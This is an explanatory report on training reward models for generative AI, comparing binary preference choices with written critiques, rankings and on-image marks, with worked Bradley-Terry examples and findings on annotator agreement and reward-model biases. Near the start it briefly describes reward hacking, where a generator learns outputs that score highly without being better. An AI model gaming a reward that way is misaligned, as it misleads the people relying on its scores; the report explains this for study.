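# Binary Preference Choices and Natural-Language Feedback as Training Signals for Reward Models

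## Reward models and the two kinds of feedback

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and another system's response, and returns a judgement of how good the response is. The other system, called the generator, might be a chatbot or a program that makes pictures from text descriptions. Developers train the reward model on feedback, usually from people, then use its judgements to pick among the generator's outputs or to change the generator itself. The feedback comes in two main kinds. A binary choice is a judgement that one of two outputs is better, with no reason given. Written feedback is a comment in ordinary language on one output or a pair of them.

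*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate account of what people value. Because the target is imperfect, a generator trained hard against it can produce outputs that score well but look no better to a person. This is known as reward hacking.

### Why developers train one, and how they use its score

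Training needs too many judgements for people to make them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of what the learning system did; a reward model fitted to those comparisons scored the rest. Judging images takes longer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, spent two months collecting human rankings for 8,878 prompts. Once trained, their model could score any number of new images without further human judgements.

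The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, in which the generator makes several outputs for one prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues chose the top image out of 64 this way. This method leaves the generator unchanged, but the user has to generate 64 images to get one.

Reinforcement learning does the computation earlier. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, explain the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from its original behaviour. They also describe a difficulty peculiar to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.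 The reward arrives only when the picture is complete, so it is hard to tell which step caused a fault. Xu and colleagues used a more direct method. They passed the gradient of the score, which gives the direction of change that would raise the score, back into one of the last denoising steps.

A score can also guide changes to the prompt without changing the generator. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) added stock phrases such as "award-winning" and "highly detailed" to users' prompts, generated images from several variants and random starting points, and kept the image with the highest score. This is trial and error because the score is only a number, whereas a written comment can also suggest what to change. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey centred on language models, Wu (2025) treats such revision after generation as a separate stage at which rewards are useful,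 alongside training and selection.

### One prompt and two images

An image generator makes two images from the prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue book." Image A is cleanly drawn, but it shows a blue cup to the left of a red book. Image B matches the prompt, but the cup's handle is twisted and its lower end doesn't meet the cup.

Someone who cares most about the request picks B. The record of that choice holds the prompt, the two images and the label "B". Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices by users of an image-generation web app, has records of this form and also allows ties. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses another field in the dataset, an identifier that groups each user's choices. The record contains nothing about colour or handles, and the label would be the same if the person had just liked the lighting in B. A reward model can learn from this one pair to rate B above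 A, but it needs many other pairs to learn that the colours decided the choice. Asking people about one attribute at a time helps only partly. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) argues that training must still separate the intended attribute from other content that varies with it.

Suppose the same person writes: "In A the colours are swapped; the cup should be red and the book blue. B gets colours and positions right, but the handle is bent and comes loose at the bottom." A comment like this on specific strengths or faults is called a critique. It includes a fault in the winning image that the label "B" omits. The critique alone does not settle which image is better, since a second person who wants a clean picture to print could agree with all of it and still choose A. If the first person adds "B is better, because wrong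 colours matter more than a bad handle", that sentence is a rationale, a written explanation of why someone preferred one output to another.

### Three types of reward model

A scalar reward model gives each output a single number, with no explanation. Developers start with a backbone, a pretrained model that already handles text or images. In the standard recipe, as *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, they replace the layer that would produce text with a small layer that produces a number. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. For the cup and the book, a scalar reward model might return 0.3 for A and 1.1 for B. It is fast, which suits reinforcement learning. *R1-Reward* (2025) makes the criticism most relevant to written feedback, that the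 standard design does not make full use of the explanations careful annotators supply.

A critique-based reward model writes a critique of an output before scoring it. In the design of *MM-RLHF* (2025), one part of the network writes the critique, and a separate scoring layer then computes a number from the prompt, the output and the critique. Anyone can read the critique, but a poor one can make the score less accurate. Wu's survey calls this type of model "semi-scalar".

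A generative reward model writes its verdict or scores as text, normally after some reasoning, and has no separate scoring layer. Given both images, it might write that A swaps the colours, that B has a damaged handle, and that B is better. Some write very little, such as one cited by Zhang and colleagues that outputs only "1" or "2". Generative models take more compute to run. Those that compare pairs also don't score single images, so picking the best of eight requires something like a knockout tournament.

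Names for the types of reward model vary between papers. "Discriminative" and "regressive" usually mean scalar. For example, *Think Before You Score* (2026), which is about generated and edited images, uses "regressive" and "generative" as its two headings.

Because a generative model commits itself in words, training can reward it for two different things. An outcome reward pays for choosing the output that the human label prefers. A process reward pays for the quality of the critique that leads to the verdict. A model that picks B "because the background is warmer" earns the whole outcome reward and, if someone checks its reasons against the human comment above, little or no process reward. (Wu uses "process" in an older sense, for rewards on the steps of the generator's own reasoning.)

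### Comments, critiques and criteria

Three sorts of text turn up around a reward model, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Text | Who writes it | When | For the cup and the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written feedback from a person | An annotator or user | After seeing the outputs | "The colours in A are swapped." |
| Critique by the reward model | The reward model | While it judges an output | "A shows a blue cup; the prompt asks for a red one." |
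| Written criterion | A person or a model | Before the verdict | "Judge only how well the objects are drawn." |

The person's comment is evidence of what they thought. The reward model's critique is a product of training and can be fluent but wrong, for instance by praising a handle that is plainly broken. *EnGRICH* (2026), which deals with text answers, separates the two when it measures critiques. A language model turns each human comment into a checklist, which is used to measure how many of the person's points the reward model's critique recovers and how much else it contains. The distinction is less clear in *MM-RLHF*, whose developers trained on enhanced versions of annotators' short notes because training directly on the notes brought no significant improvement. The model therefore learned from text that was not purely what people had written.

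A criterion is different again because it can change the right answer. A wins under "judge only how well the objects are drawn", but B wins under "judge only whether the colours match the prompt". In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which every test item includes a criterion and the human label holds only under that criterion. They call the criteria "free-form preferences", but these are not comments on the outputs. Annotators wrote them from the prompt and labelled the pairs afterwards. A language model wrote the criteria for much of the training data. *RewardVerse* (2026), on generated video, trains the reward model to write its own rubric, a structured list of criteria, before it scores.

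### Making images and answering questions about them

The word "multimodal" describes two different kinds of system. A system with multimodal output produces an image, a video, a sound or an interface, such as a drawing of a red cup and a blue book. A system with multimodal input receives an image or a video and answers in text. It might reply "The cup is red" when given a picture of the cup and book, and its reward model judges that sentence.

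A paper's title is a poor guide to whether the outputs being judged are text or visual. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on pairs of text answers to questions about videos, while *VideoScore2* (2025) judges generated videos. *BaseReward*, *R1-Reward* and *MM-RLHF* all deal with text answers, although each has "multimodal" in its full title. Interfaces are harder to classify because the generator writes code. This report treats them as visual output if the judge looks at the rendered screen.

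There are good reasons to doubt that a finding about text also holds for images, or the reverse. A critique of text can quote a false sentence and correct it, but a critique of an image depends on seeing the flaw first, and a backbone that reasons well in words may still miss a bent handle. The generators also differ. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the likelihood that the model would produce a given answer, which a language model can compute. Xu and colleagues note that diffusion models offer no such likelihood for a finished image.

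Jin and colleagues tested this directly by training the same backbone on different data and measuring accuracy with ties allowed as an answer. Training on text answers about images gave 59.6% on answers of that kind and 41.5% on generated images. Training on generated images and videos nearly reversed the figures, with 45.8% on text answers about images and 58.9% on generated images. The divide is partial, because the model trained on text answers did about as well on generated audio as on text answers about images, and training on everything together kept most of both skills. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that results about text answers also hold for generated images. Speech and other audio have had less attention than text or images. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found only a handful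 of studies on speech.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it agrees with the human choice. Random guessing gives 50% when there are no ties. Kirstain and colleagues allow ties and award half a point when only the label or only the prediction is a tie, which raises their random baseline to 56.8%. Models that see both outputs at once may favour whichever comes first. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents every pair in both orders and counts both answers.

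A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs. ImageReward, the model that Xu and colleagues trained, scored 65% on their own test set, about the rate at which two of their annotators agreed. On the generated images in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, it scored 54%, where human agreement is above 90%. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do worse because they learned from the output of older generators. That is plausible, but the benchmark also leaves out pairs that nearly every AI judge on a panel found easy, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

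Average accuracy can also hide the faults that interest us most. *DPOK* (2023) trained an image generator against ImageReward, but first checked the reward model's accuracy by type of prompt. It was 86% for colour, 80% for location and 65% for complex prompts from real users. Our cup and book example combines colour and location in one sentence. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how much better one output was than the other, or whether the reward model's choice was based on sensible criteria.

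### A short history

Learning from human preferences is older than 2017, but Christiano and colleagues brought it to deep reinforcement learning that year, with people choosing between clips of simulated robots and Atari games that lasted one to two seconds. Lambert and colleagues trace its use in language models from 2019 onwards, first for summarisation, then for question answering and general chat. Large datasets of image preferences followed within a few months of each other in 2023. *Human Preference Score* (2023) gathered choices that 2,659 users had made on a Discord server. ImageReward added 136,892 compared pairs from trained annotators, and Pick-a-Pic added more than 500,000 examples from users of its web app. By June, *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) had 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images. The early image reward models trained on such data gave a single score. Later ones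 gave separate scores for aspects such as visual quality and fit to the prompt, and by 2025 models such as *VideoScore2* were also writing out their reasoning. The older data is still used. In October 2026, *Personalize at Test Time* fitted individual tastes from the Pick-a-Pic records of 631 people.

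## How choices and written comments are collected

### Forced choices and ties

A forced choice is the easiest task for an annotator, who sees a prompt and two outputs and clicks the better one. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected choices between images this way for *HPSv3*. Annotators considered aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. To qualify, each had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main set.

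An annotator who can't tell which of two images is better still has to pick one, and in the data that guess looks the same as a firm preference. When many people judge the same pair, split votes reveal the guessing. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95%. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves few close calls for training the reward model. Votes can also split because people want different things. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two annotators who like their coffee at different temperatures. If developers pool the choices without recording who made them, the model learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys.

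Position on the screen can also affect which option people choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an old experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The usual precaution is to shuffle the options. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), the researchers randomised left and right for every comparison and hid which system had made each video.

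A tie option lets undecided annotators avoid picking a winner, but its meaning depends on the wording. For *TV2TV* (2025), annotators compared the visual quality of two generated videos on a five-step scale, from the left video being "significantly better" to the right video being "significantly better". The middle option covered both being unsure and finding the videos equally good or bad, so the response doesn't show which the annotator meant. The scale also records strength of preference, although one person's "marginally" may be another's "significantly". *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* divides ties into "both good" and "both bad", which keeps some information about quality that a plain tie loses. Its annotators compared videos separately on three qualities, including fidelity to the request, so a video could win on one and lose on another.

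### Rankings and ratings

An annotator can also rank more than two outputs. A ranking of *n* outputs implies *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so ranking nine images gives 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because one misplaced image can make several of them wrong.

Researchers can also do the reverse and build a ranking from choices. For *TIT-Score* (2025), a team of 15 voted on pairs of images from 13 generators. An image won outright if at least eight people expressed a preference and 75% of them favoured it. The most experienced reviewers settled the contentious pairs, declaring a tie only as a last resort. A procedure inspired by sorting algorithms then turned the results into a ranking. Either way, a single ranking can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

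Annotators can rate one output at a time, which saves work when there are many generators to compare. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected ratings as well as choices, to offset possible biases in pairwise comparison. Its nine generators produced 36 pairs of videos per prompt, but only nine videos to rate.

Ratings on named qualities come closer to an explanation, because they show where an output did well or badly. For the 64,390 pairs of videos in *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on motion, fit to the prompt and visual quality. The developers mixed in test pairs to catch inattentive annotators. They then combined the three ratings into a total, counting motion and fit each twice as much as visual quality because they vary more between random starting points, not because people care about them more.

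Such weights can decide the label. Suppose an annotator scores image A of the cup and book 1 for fit and 3 for visual quality, and scores image B 3 for fit and 1 for visual quality. Image B wins 7 to 5 if fit counts double, but image A wins 7 to 5 if visual quality does. The annotator doesn't influence the weighting unless someone asks them which criterion matters more.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

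*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the answer with the higher rating also wins a direct comparison, as it usually would if ratings and choices measured the same thing. For 500 pairs of text answers, one group of 13 people rated each answer from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the two answers in each pair, with "equal" allowed. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on 42,000 pairs.

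| Result for a pair of text answers | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner from ratings and choices | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal by both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The human ratings and choices contradicted each other on 59.4% of pairs. Most of these contradictions involved a tie, which raters can easily produce by accident on a seven-point scale. Outright reversals made up 14.2% of all pairs, but about a third of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner.

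The headline figure probably overstates the effect of the method, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the ratings and the choices is about 63% by the same rule, so much of the contradiction could be ordinary disagreement between people.

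Their evidence from training is stronger. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference system, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the model trained on ratings. An experiment that compares two kinds of feedback can therefore favour one of them simply because it judges the results by a similar method.

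### Free comments

In a text box, the annotator can say what is wrong, where it is, how to fix it and how much it matters, but can also leave things out. Someone who writes only about the swapped colours in image A may have missed the bent handle in image B, or may have seen it and not cared, and a reward model can't be trained to distinguish these cases from the comment alone. Comments also vary in usefulness. For example, "B looks nicer" adds almost nothing to a click on B.

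People can also write comments justifying a choice they did not make. In the main human experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between AI-written text answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". Other explanations still fitted the original choice, or were vague enough to fit either answer. People may be little better at noticing swapped pictures, as they missed 87% of swaps in the original version of the experiment, which used faces.

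This shows that people can give a fluent reason that did not cause their choice. It does not mean that they invent 91% of their reasons, because annotation interfaces don't normally swap the outputs. A comment such as "the handle is bent" is safer because anyone can check it against the image. Asking for faults or decision criteria before the choice should also help, and Wu recommends testing such procedures.

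### Marks on the image: RichHF-18K

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, built the RichHF-18K dataset around the idea that some faults are easier to point at than to describe. It covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic. Three people from a trained group of 27 annotated each image. The work took about 3,000 hours in total, or a little over three minutes per person per image.

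The annotator sees the image on the left and its prompt on the right, and then:

1. clicks on places in the image that contain artefacts or look implausible, and, with a second kind of point, on places that do not match the prompt;
2. clicks on the words of the prompt that the image leaves out or gets wrong;
3. gives four scores from 1 to 5, for plausibility, alignment with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

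Each point stands for a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. Liang and colleagues preferred points to boxes because points are much faster to place. The guidelines define artefacts as distorted bodies or faces, distorted objects, garbled text, nonsensical content and excessive blur, with a category for anything else. Annotators give the scores last so that they can base them on the faults they have just marked.

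For image A of the cup and book, the annotator would click on "red" and "blue" in the prompt and on both objects in the picture. For image B, they would put artefact points on the twisted handle and the gap below it. The record would show where B is faulty, but it would not contain the word "twisted" or a description of how the handle should look. RichHF-18K therefore records the location of a fault more precisely than a typical comment does, but it gives less information about what is wrong.

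The protocol works poorly for missing objects. If the book were missing from the image, the annotator could click on "book" in the prompt but would have no obvious place to click in the image. Liang and colleagues give this ambiguity as a possible reason their model predicted mismatched areas less well than artefacts. They also found that annotators marked faces and hands more than necessary, partly because people naturally look there.

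The researchers combined the three annotations by averaging the scores, taking a majority vote on each word and turning the points into an average heat map. The three scores matched exactly for about 25% of images and fell within one point of each other for about 85%, though agreement within one point is a fairly loose test on a five-point scale.

They then trained a model to predict these annotations for a new image, producing two heat maps, four scores and a copy of the prompt with the problem words flagged. Its plausibility scores correlated with the human scores at up to 0.69, compared with 0.01 for PickScore, the scalar reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic's binary choices. PickScore never trained on these scores, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback, but it suggests that a model can learn which image people prefer while learning almost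 nothing about distortions. The new model was much weaker at flagging problem words. It found about a third of the words that annotators had marked, and about 60% of the words it flagged were correct.

Liang and colleagues used the predictions to improve Muse, an image generator of a different type from those that made the training images. They generated eight images with Muse for each of 12,564 prompts and kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility if its score passed a threshold. They then fine-tuned Muse on the images they kept. Six people compared the old and new versions on 100 new prompts. They preferred the new version 52% of the time and the old one 17%, and rated the rest about equal. The researchers also used the heat maps to erase and redraw faulty areas, and the aesthetic score to guide another generator, but they gave only examples of the results, not measurements.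 The fine-tuning test used only the scores, and the researchers left for later the question of whether the marks themselves improve training.

*GeneVA* (2025) extended the approach to generated video and added written comments. Annotators watched each video to the end, then went back through it to mark the location of each artefact. They assigned each artefact a category, such as motion or physics, and described it in writing. They rated visual quality and fit to the prompt last, as in RichHF-18K.

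### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates depend heavily on how ties are counted. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, had three people compare the same 400 pairs of generated images. When two annotators both chose an image, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 75.6%. For generated videos of people, *PhyMotion* (2026) treated a tie as compatible with either choice, so two annotators disagreed only if they picked different videos. That rule would give about 86% agreement on the image comparisons from Li and colleagues.

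Kappa statistics adjust agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports an average of 0.681 over pairs of annotators, with individual pairs ranging from 0.405 to 0.874. The studies use different versions of kappa, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in tasks probably explains the gap. Li's annotators chose the image they preferred, whereas in the second study only one image met the prompt's requirements and annotators checked details such as counts and colours.

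The choice of pairs also affects how often annotators agree. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% on their images, compared with 59.9% for the 2023 dataset behind Human Preference Score v2, and credit better dataset construction. But they also added high-quality photographs and images from newer generators to the older material, and some of these pairs may have been easier to judge.

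Long videos are hard to judge, even for people who take their time. For *NarrLV* (2025), three annotators judged each pair and spent roughly three to six minutes per video, yet on some pairs they gave three different answers.

### Fixing the criterion before the choice

In Omni-Reward, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues in which each label holds only under a written criterion, one pair of images can support several test items with different labels:

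| Criterion for the cup and the book | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "The colours should match the prompt." | B |
| "The objects should be free of distortion." | A |
| "The cup should be to the left of the book." | Tie |

Without the criterion, the first two labels would look like a disagreement between annotators. With it, both are correct.

The benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. In four tasks, the outputs are text answers to questions about text, images, video or audio. In the other five, they are generated images, videos, audio or 3D objects, or edited images. Three doctoral students read the task, examined both outputs, wrote one or more criteria and then labelled the pair. Seeing the outputs first helped them find criteria that mattered, but it also let them write criteria to suit a preference they had already formed. The team removed 23% of items because the criteria were too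 vague or too narrow, and 15% because the labels conflicted.

The training data combines 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 pairs that have a criterion. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to support one of the outputs in an existing pair, and three other models checked the label. This is much cheaper than asking people, but the criteria are not evidence of what any person wanted.

The scalar reward model trained on all this data reached 73.7% accuracy without ties and 65.4% with them. The best general-purpose model in the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5% with ties. Removing the criterion data from training lowered the reward model's score to 58.7%. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 54.9% on text answers to text prompts and from 64.1% to 61.1% on generated videos, but rose slightly on generated images, from 58.4% to 59.1%. The strongest model on generated images was Human Preference Score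 v2, which was trained on plain choices and scored 63.9%. That score may overstate its accuracy, because some of the test images came from its own dataset.

Models have the most trouble following a criterion when it conflicts with their default preferences. Jin and colleagues first asked models for a preference without any criterion, then separated the items where the criterion reversed that preference. Accuracy on those items was 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini. A reward model that is told what to judge can evidently still judge by its general preferences.

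### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Some feedback can be collected without an annotation interface, from what users do and write during ordinary use. Ma and colleagues took part of their data from Midjourney, an image generator that returns four images per prompt and records which one the user selects. In text chats, users give written feedback such as "No, I wanted..." or "Thank you!"

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for user feedback in a public collection of conversations with language models. They counted five kinds: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They checked a sample of 223 conversations by hand and found feedback in 77. They then used a language model to extract 173,859 examples from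 334,319 conversations.

The extraction was noisy. In the hand-checked sample, 43% of the passages the model flagged as feedback were correct, and it found 58% of the actual feedback. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. A lack of feedback is therefore weak evidence that a user was dissatisfied.

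Even so, fine-tuning on the positive examples helped. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned versions of three language models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals had not been trained as chat assistants, so they were easy to beat.

The same approach could work for an image generator that takes requests in conversation. A user who received image A might reply, "No, the cup should be red." This reply identifies the fault and the correction, and collecting it takes no extra work. It would not show whether the user would have accepted image B, which has the right colours but a broken handle.

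## Training a reward model on binary choices

### The loss and one training step

Before training, a scalar reward model's scores have nothing to do with what people prefer. Training changes its weights until the image that people chose in each pair tends to get the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two images made from the same prompt, the probability that a person picks B is

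P(B preferred to A) = σ(*r*(B) − *r*(A)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

When the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability that the person picks B is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *r*(B) − *r*(A) grows. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is −log σ(*r*(B) − *r*(A)) if the person picked B and −log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) if the person picked A.

Suppose the reward model gives a reward of 0.3 to image A of the cup and book and 0.8 to image B, and the person chose B. The gap is 0.5, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(0.5) − 1, or −0.38. It is negative because a wider gap would lower the loss, so training pushes B's reward up and A's down equally. If training changed each reward directly by a tenth of the gradient, B's would rise to 0.84, A's would fall to 0.26, and the predicted probability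 would become 0.64. In practice, training changes the network's weights, which also shifts the rewards of other images.

| Gap in favour of the chosen image | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely affect its training, and pairs that it ranks incorrectly have the largest effect. A misclick on an easy pair therefore distorts the model more than a misclick on a close one.

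A single label doesn't record how strongly someone prefers B, but the share of people who choose B can indicate the strength of the preference. If 62% choose B, the total loss over their choices is lowest when the reward gap is about 0.5. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* proves a general version of this. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and any two outputs can come up for comparison, the best-fitting reward for each output is the logarithm of the weight the annotators' preferences give it, plus a constant. Unanimous labels don't determine the size of the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

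### The network

The backbone takes the image and prompt together and produces a long list of numbers representing both. The scoring layer turns this list into one reward. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) add one such layer to a 27-billion-parameter backbone. The layer's input is the backbone's output at one extra token placed after the image and prompt.

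Ma and colleagues trained the reward model HPSv3 on more than a million choices between images. It consists of a backbone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and a scoring network of a few small layers, and they trained all the weights. They also tried other backbones with the same data. On their own test set, accuracy was 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter backbone, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter version and 63.5% with CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions. The smaller Qwen2-VL did worse than CLIP on ImageReward's test set, so a newer type of backbone doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

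Ma and colleagues changed the loss to allow for unreliable labels. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's reward, and the probability of a choice is the average of σ over the possible rewards. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 0.5, so the model can be less certain about close calls. The change raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on their own test set and 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic's, but the choice of backbone had a much larger effect.

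On the HPSv3 test set, the older reward models PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 scored only 65.6% and 65.3%. HPSv3 had the advantage of training on images from the same collection. It ranked 11 image generators in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for Human Preference Score v2.

### Scores from different prompts

Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the loss. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that choices can determine all the rewards up to one shared constant if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Reward model datasets usually lack such chains between prompts, because annotators compare images made from the same prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the constant can therefore differ between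 prompts. The network's shared weights will produce some constant for each prompt, but the labels provide no evidence that it is right. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

If the best image of the cup and book scores 0.8 and a mediocre picture of a lake scores 2.1, the lake picture is not necessarily better. The prompt-specific constant does no harm in best-of-N selection, because all the candidates share a prompt. In reinforcement learning, Ban and colleagues cancel the constant by subtracting the average reward of the 24 images generated from the same prompt. A fixed cut-off is riskier. Keeping only images that score above 1 could discard every image of the cup and book and keep some poor lake pictures. Ratings avoid much of this problem because the annotators use a common scale, such as 1 to 5.

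### Learning the wrong reason from correct labels

The labels also don't show which quality decided each choice. For example, image B of the cup and book might be more saturated than image A and also have the right colours on the right objects. If the person picks B only because it matches the prompt, the label is correct but doesn't show that reason.

A reward model with only two features illustrates how training uses this label. Its reward is *m* times a measure of how well the image matches the prompt, plus *s* times a measure of saturation. At the start, *m* is 0 and *s* is 1. Image B is 0.5 higher on saturation, so the gap is 0.5 and the gradient on it is −0.38, as before. B is only 0.1 higher on the match measure because the backbone is barely sensitive to the swapped colours. The gradient on each weight is −0.38 times the difference in that feature, or −0.19 for saturation and −0.04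 for the match. Saturation therefore gets about five times as much credit as the match, even though it didn't affect the choice.

The error could cancel out over a whole dataset if saturated images lost as often as they won. But if people tend to choose the more saturated image, or if better generators tend to make saturated images, "prefer saturated colours" will predict many choices correctly. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels without being the reason for them. It fails when a saturated image with swapped colours is compared with a muted image that follows the prompt. If such pairs are rare in the test set as well, pairwise accuracy will hardly reveal the problem.

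Li and colleagues trained a scoring layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The resulting reward model scored 36% on a benchmark of text answers about images, which is worse than chance. When choosing among several captions, it selected ones with more invented details. Human and model-written captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the labels didn't show which difference mattered.

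### Shortcuts in existing image reward models

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found colour biases in public reward models. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, they used nine of these models to choose training images for inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. Human Preference Score v2 favoured bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured the opposite. Both models learned from people's choices between generated images, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the images and people in each dataset.

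The effect also depends on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that training with Human Preference Score v2 made one inpainting model's images unnaturally vivid but improved those of another model whose output was plainer. Ma and colleagues also saw oversaturated images when they used PickScore for repeated selection and refinement. A reward model's effect on a particular generator is therefore hard to predict from the reward model's average preferences.

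To make their own reward model less sensitive to such features, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images and added noise. This method works only for features that developers can identify and alter without changing which image is better.

Faces are a harder case because the people making the choices share the bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate each face's attractiveness. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the photographs, participants tended to rank faces higher if they found them more attractive. This tendency was weaker, but still present, when participants were asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

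Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes, such as hair colour and age, one at a time in 100 photographs and scored the 16,000 results with reward models. For PickScore, Human Preference Score v2.1, HPSv3 and a model called MPS, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward, attractiveness ranked fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's annotators were told to judge fidelity, fit to the prompt and harmlessness, which may explain the smaller effect. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that ImageReward and the Human Preference Score model generally gave the highest scores to images of White people.

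### Same image, different prompts

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested whether image reward models can recognize what prompts describe. They gave each model an image with one correct and one wrong description and checked which description scored higher. The eight tests covered counting, positions and which attribute belongs to which object. Average accuracy was 68.5% for ImageReward, 63.8% for PickScore and 76.5% for HPSv3. ImageReward and PickScore were close to chance on a test of simple positions, such as whether one object is above another.

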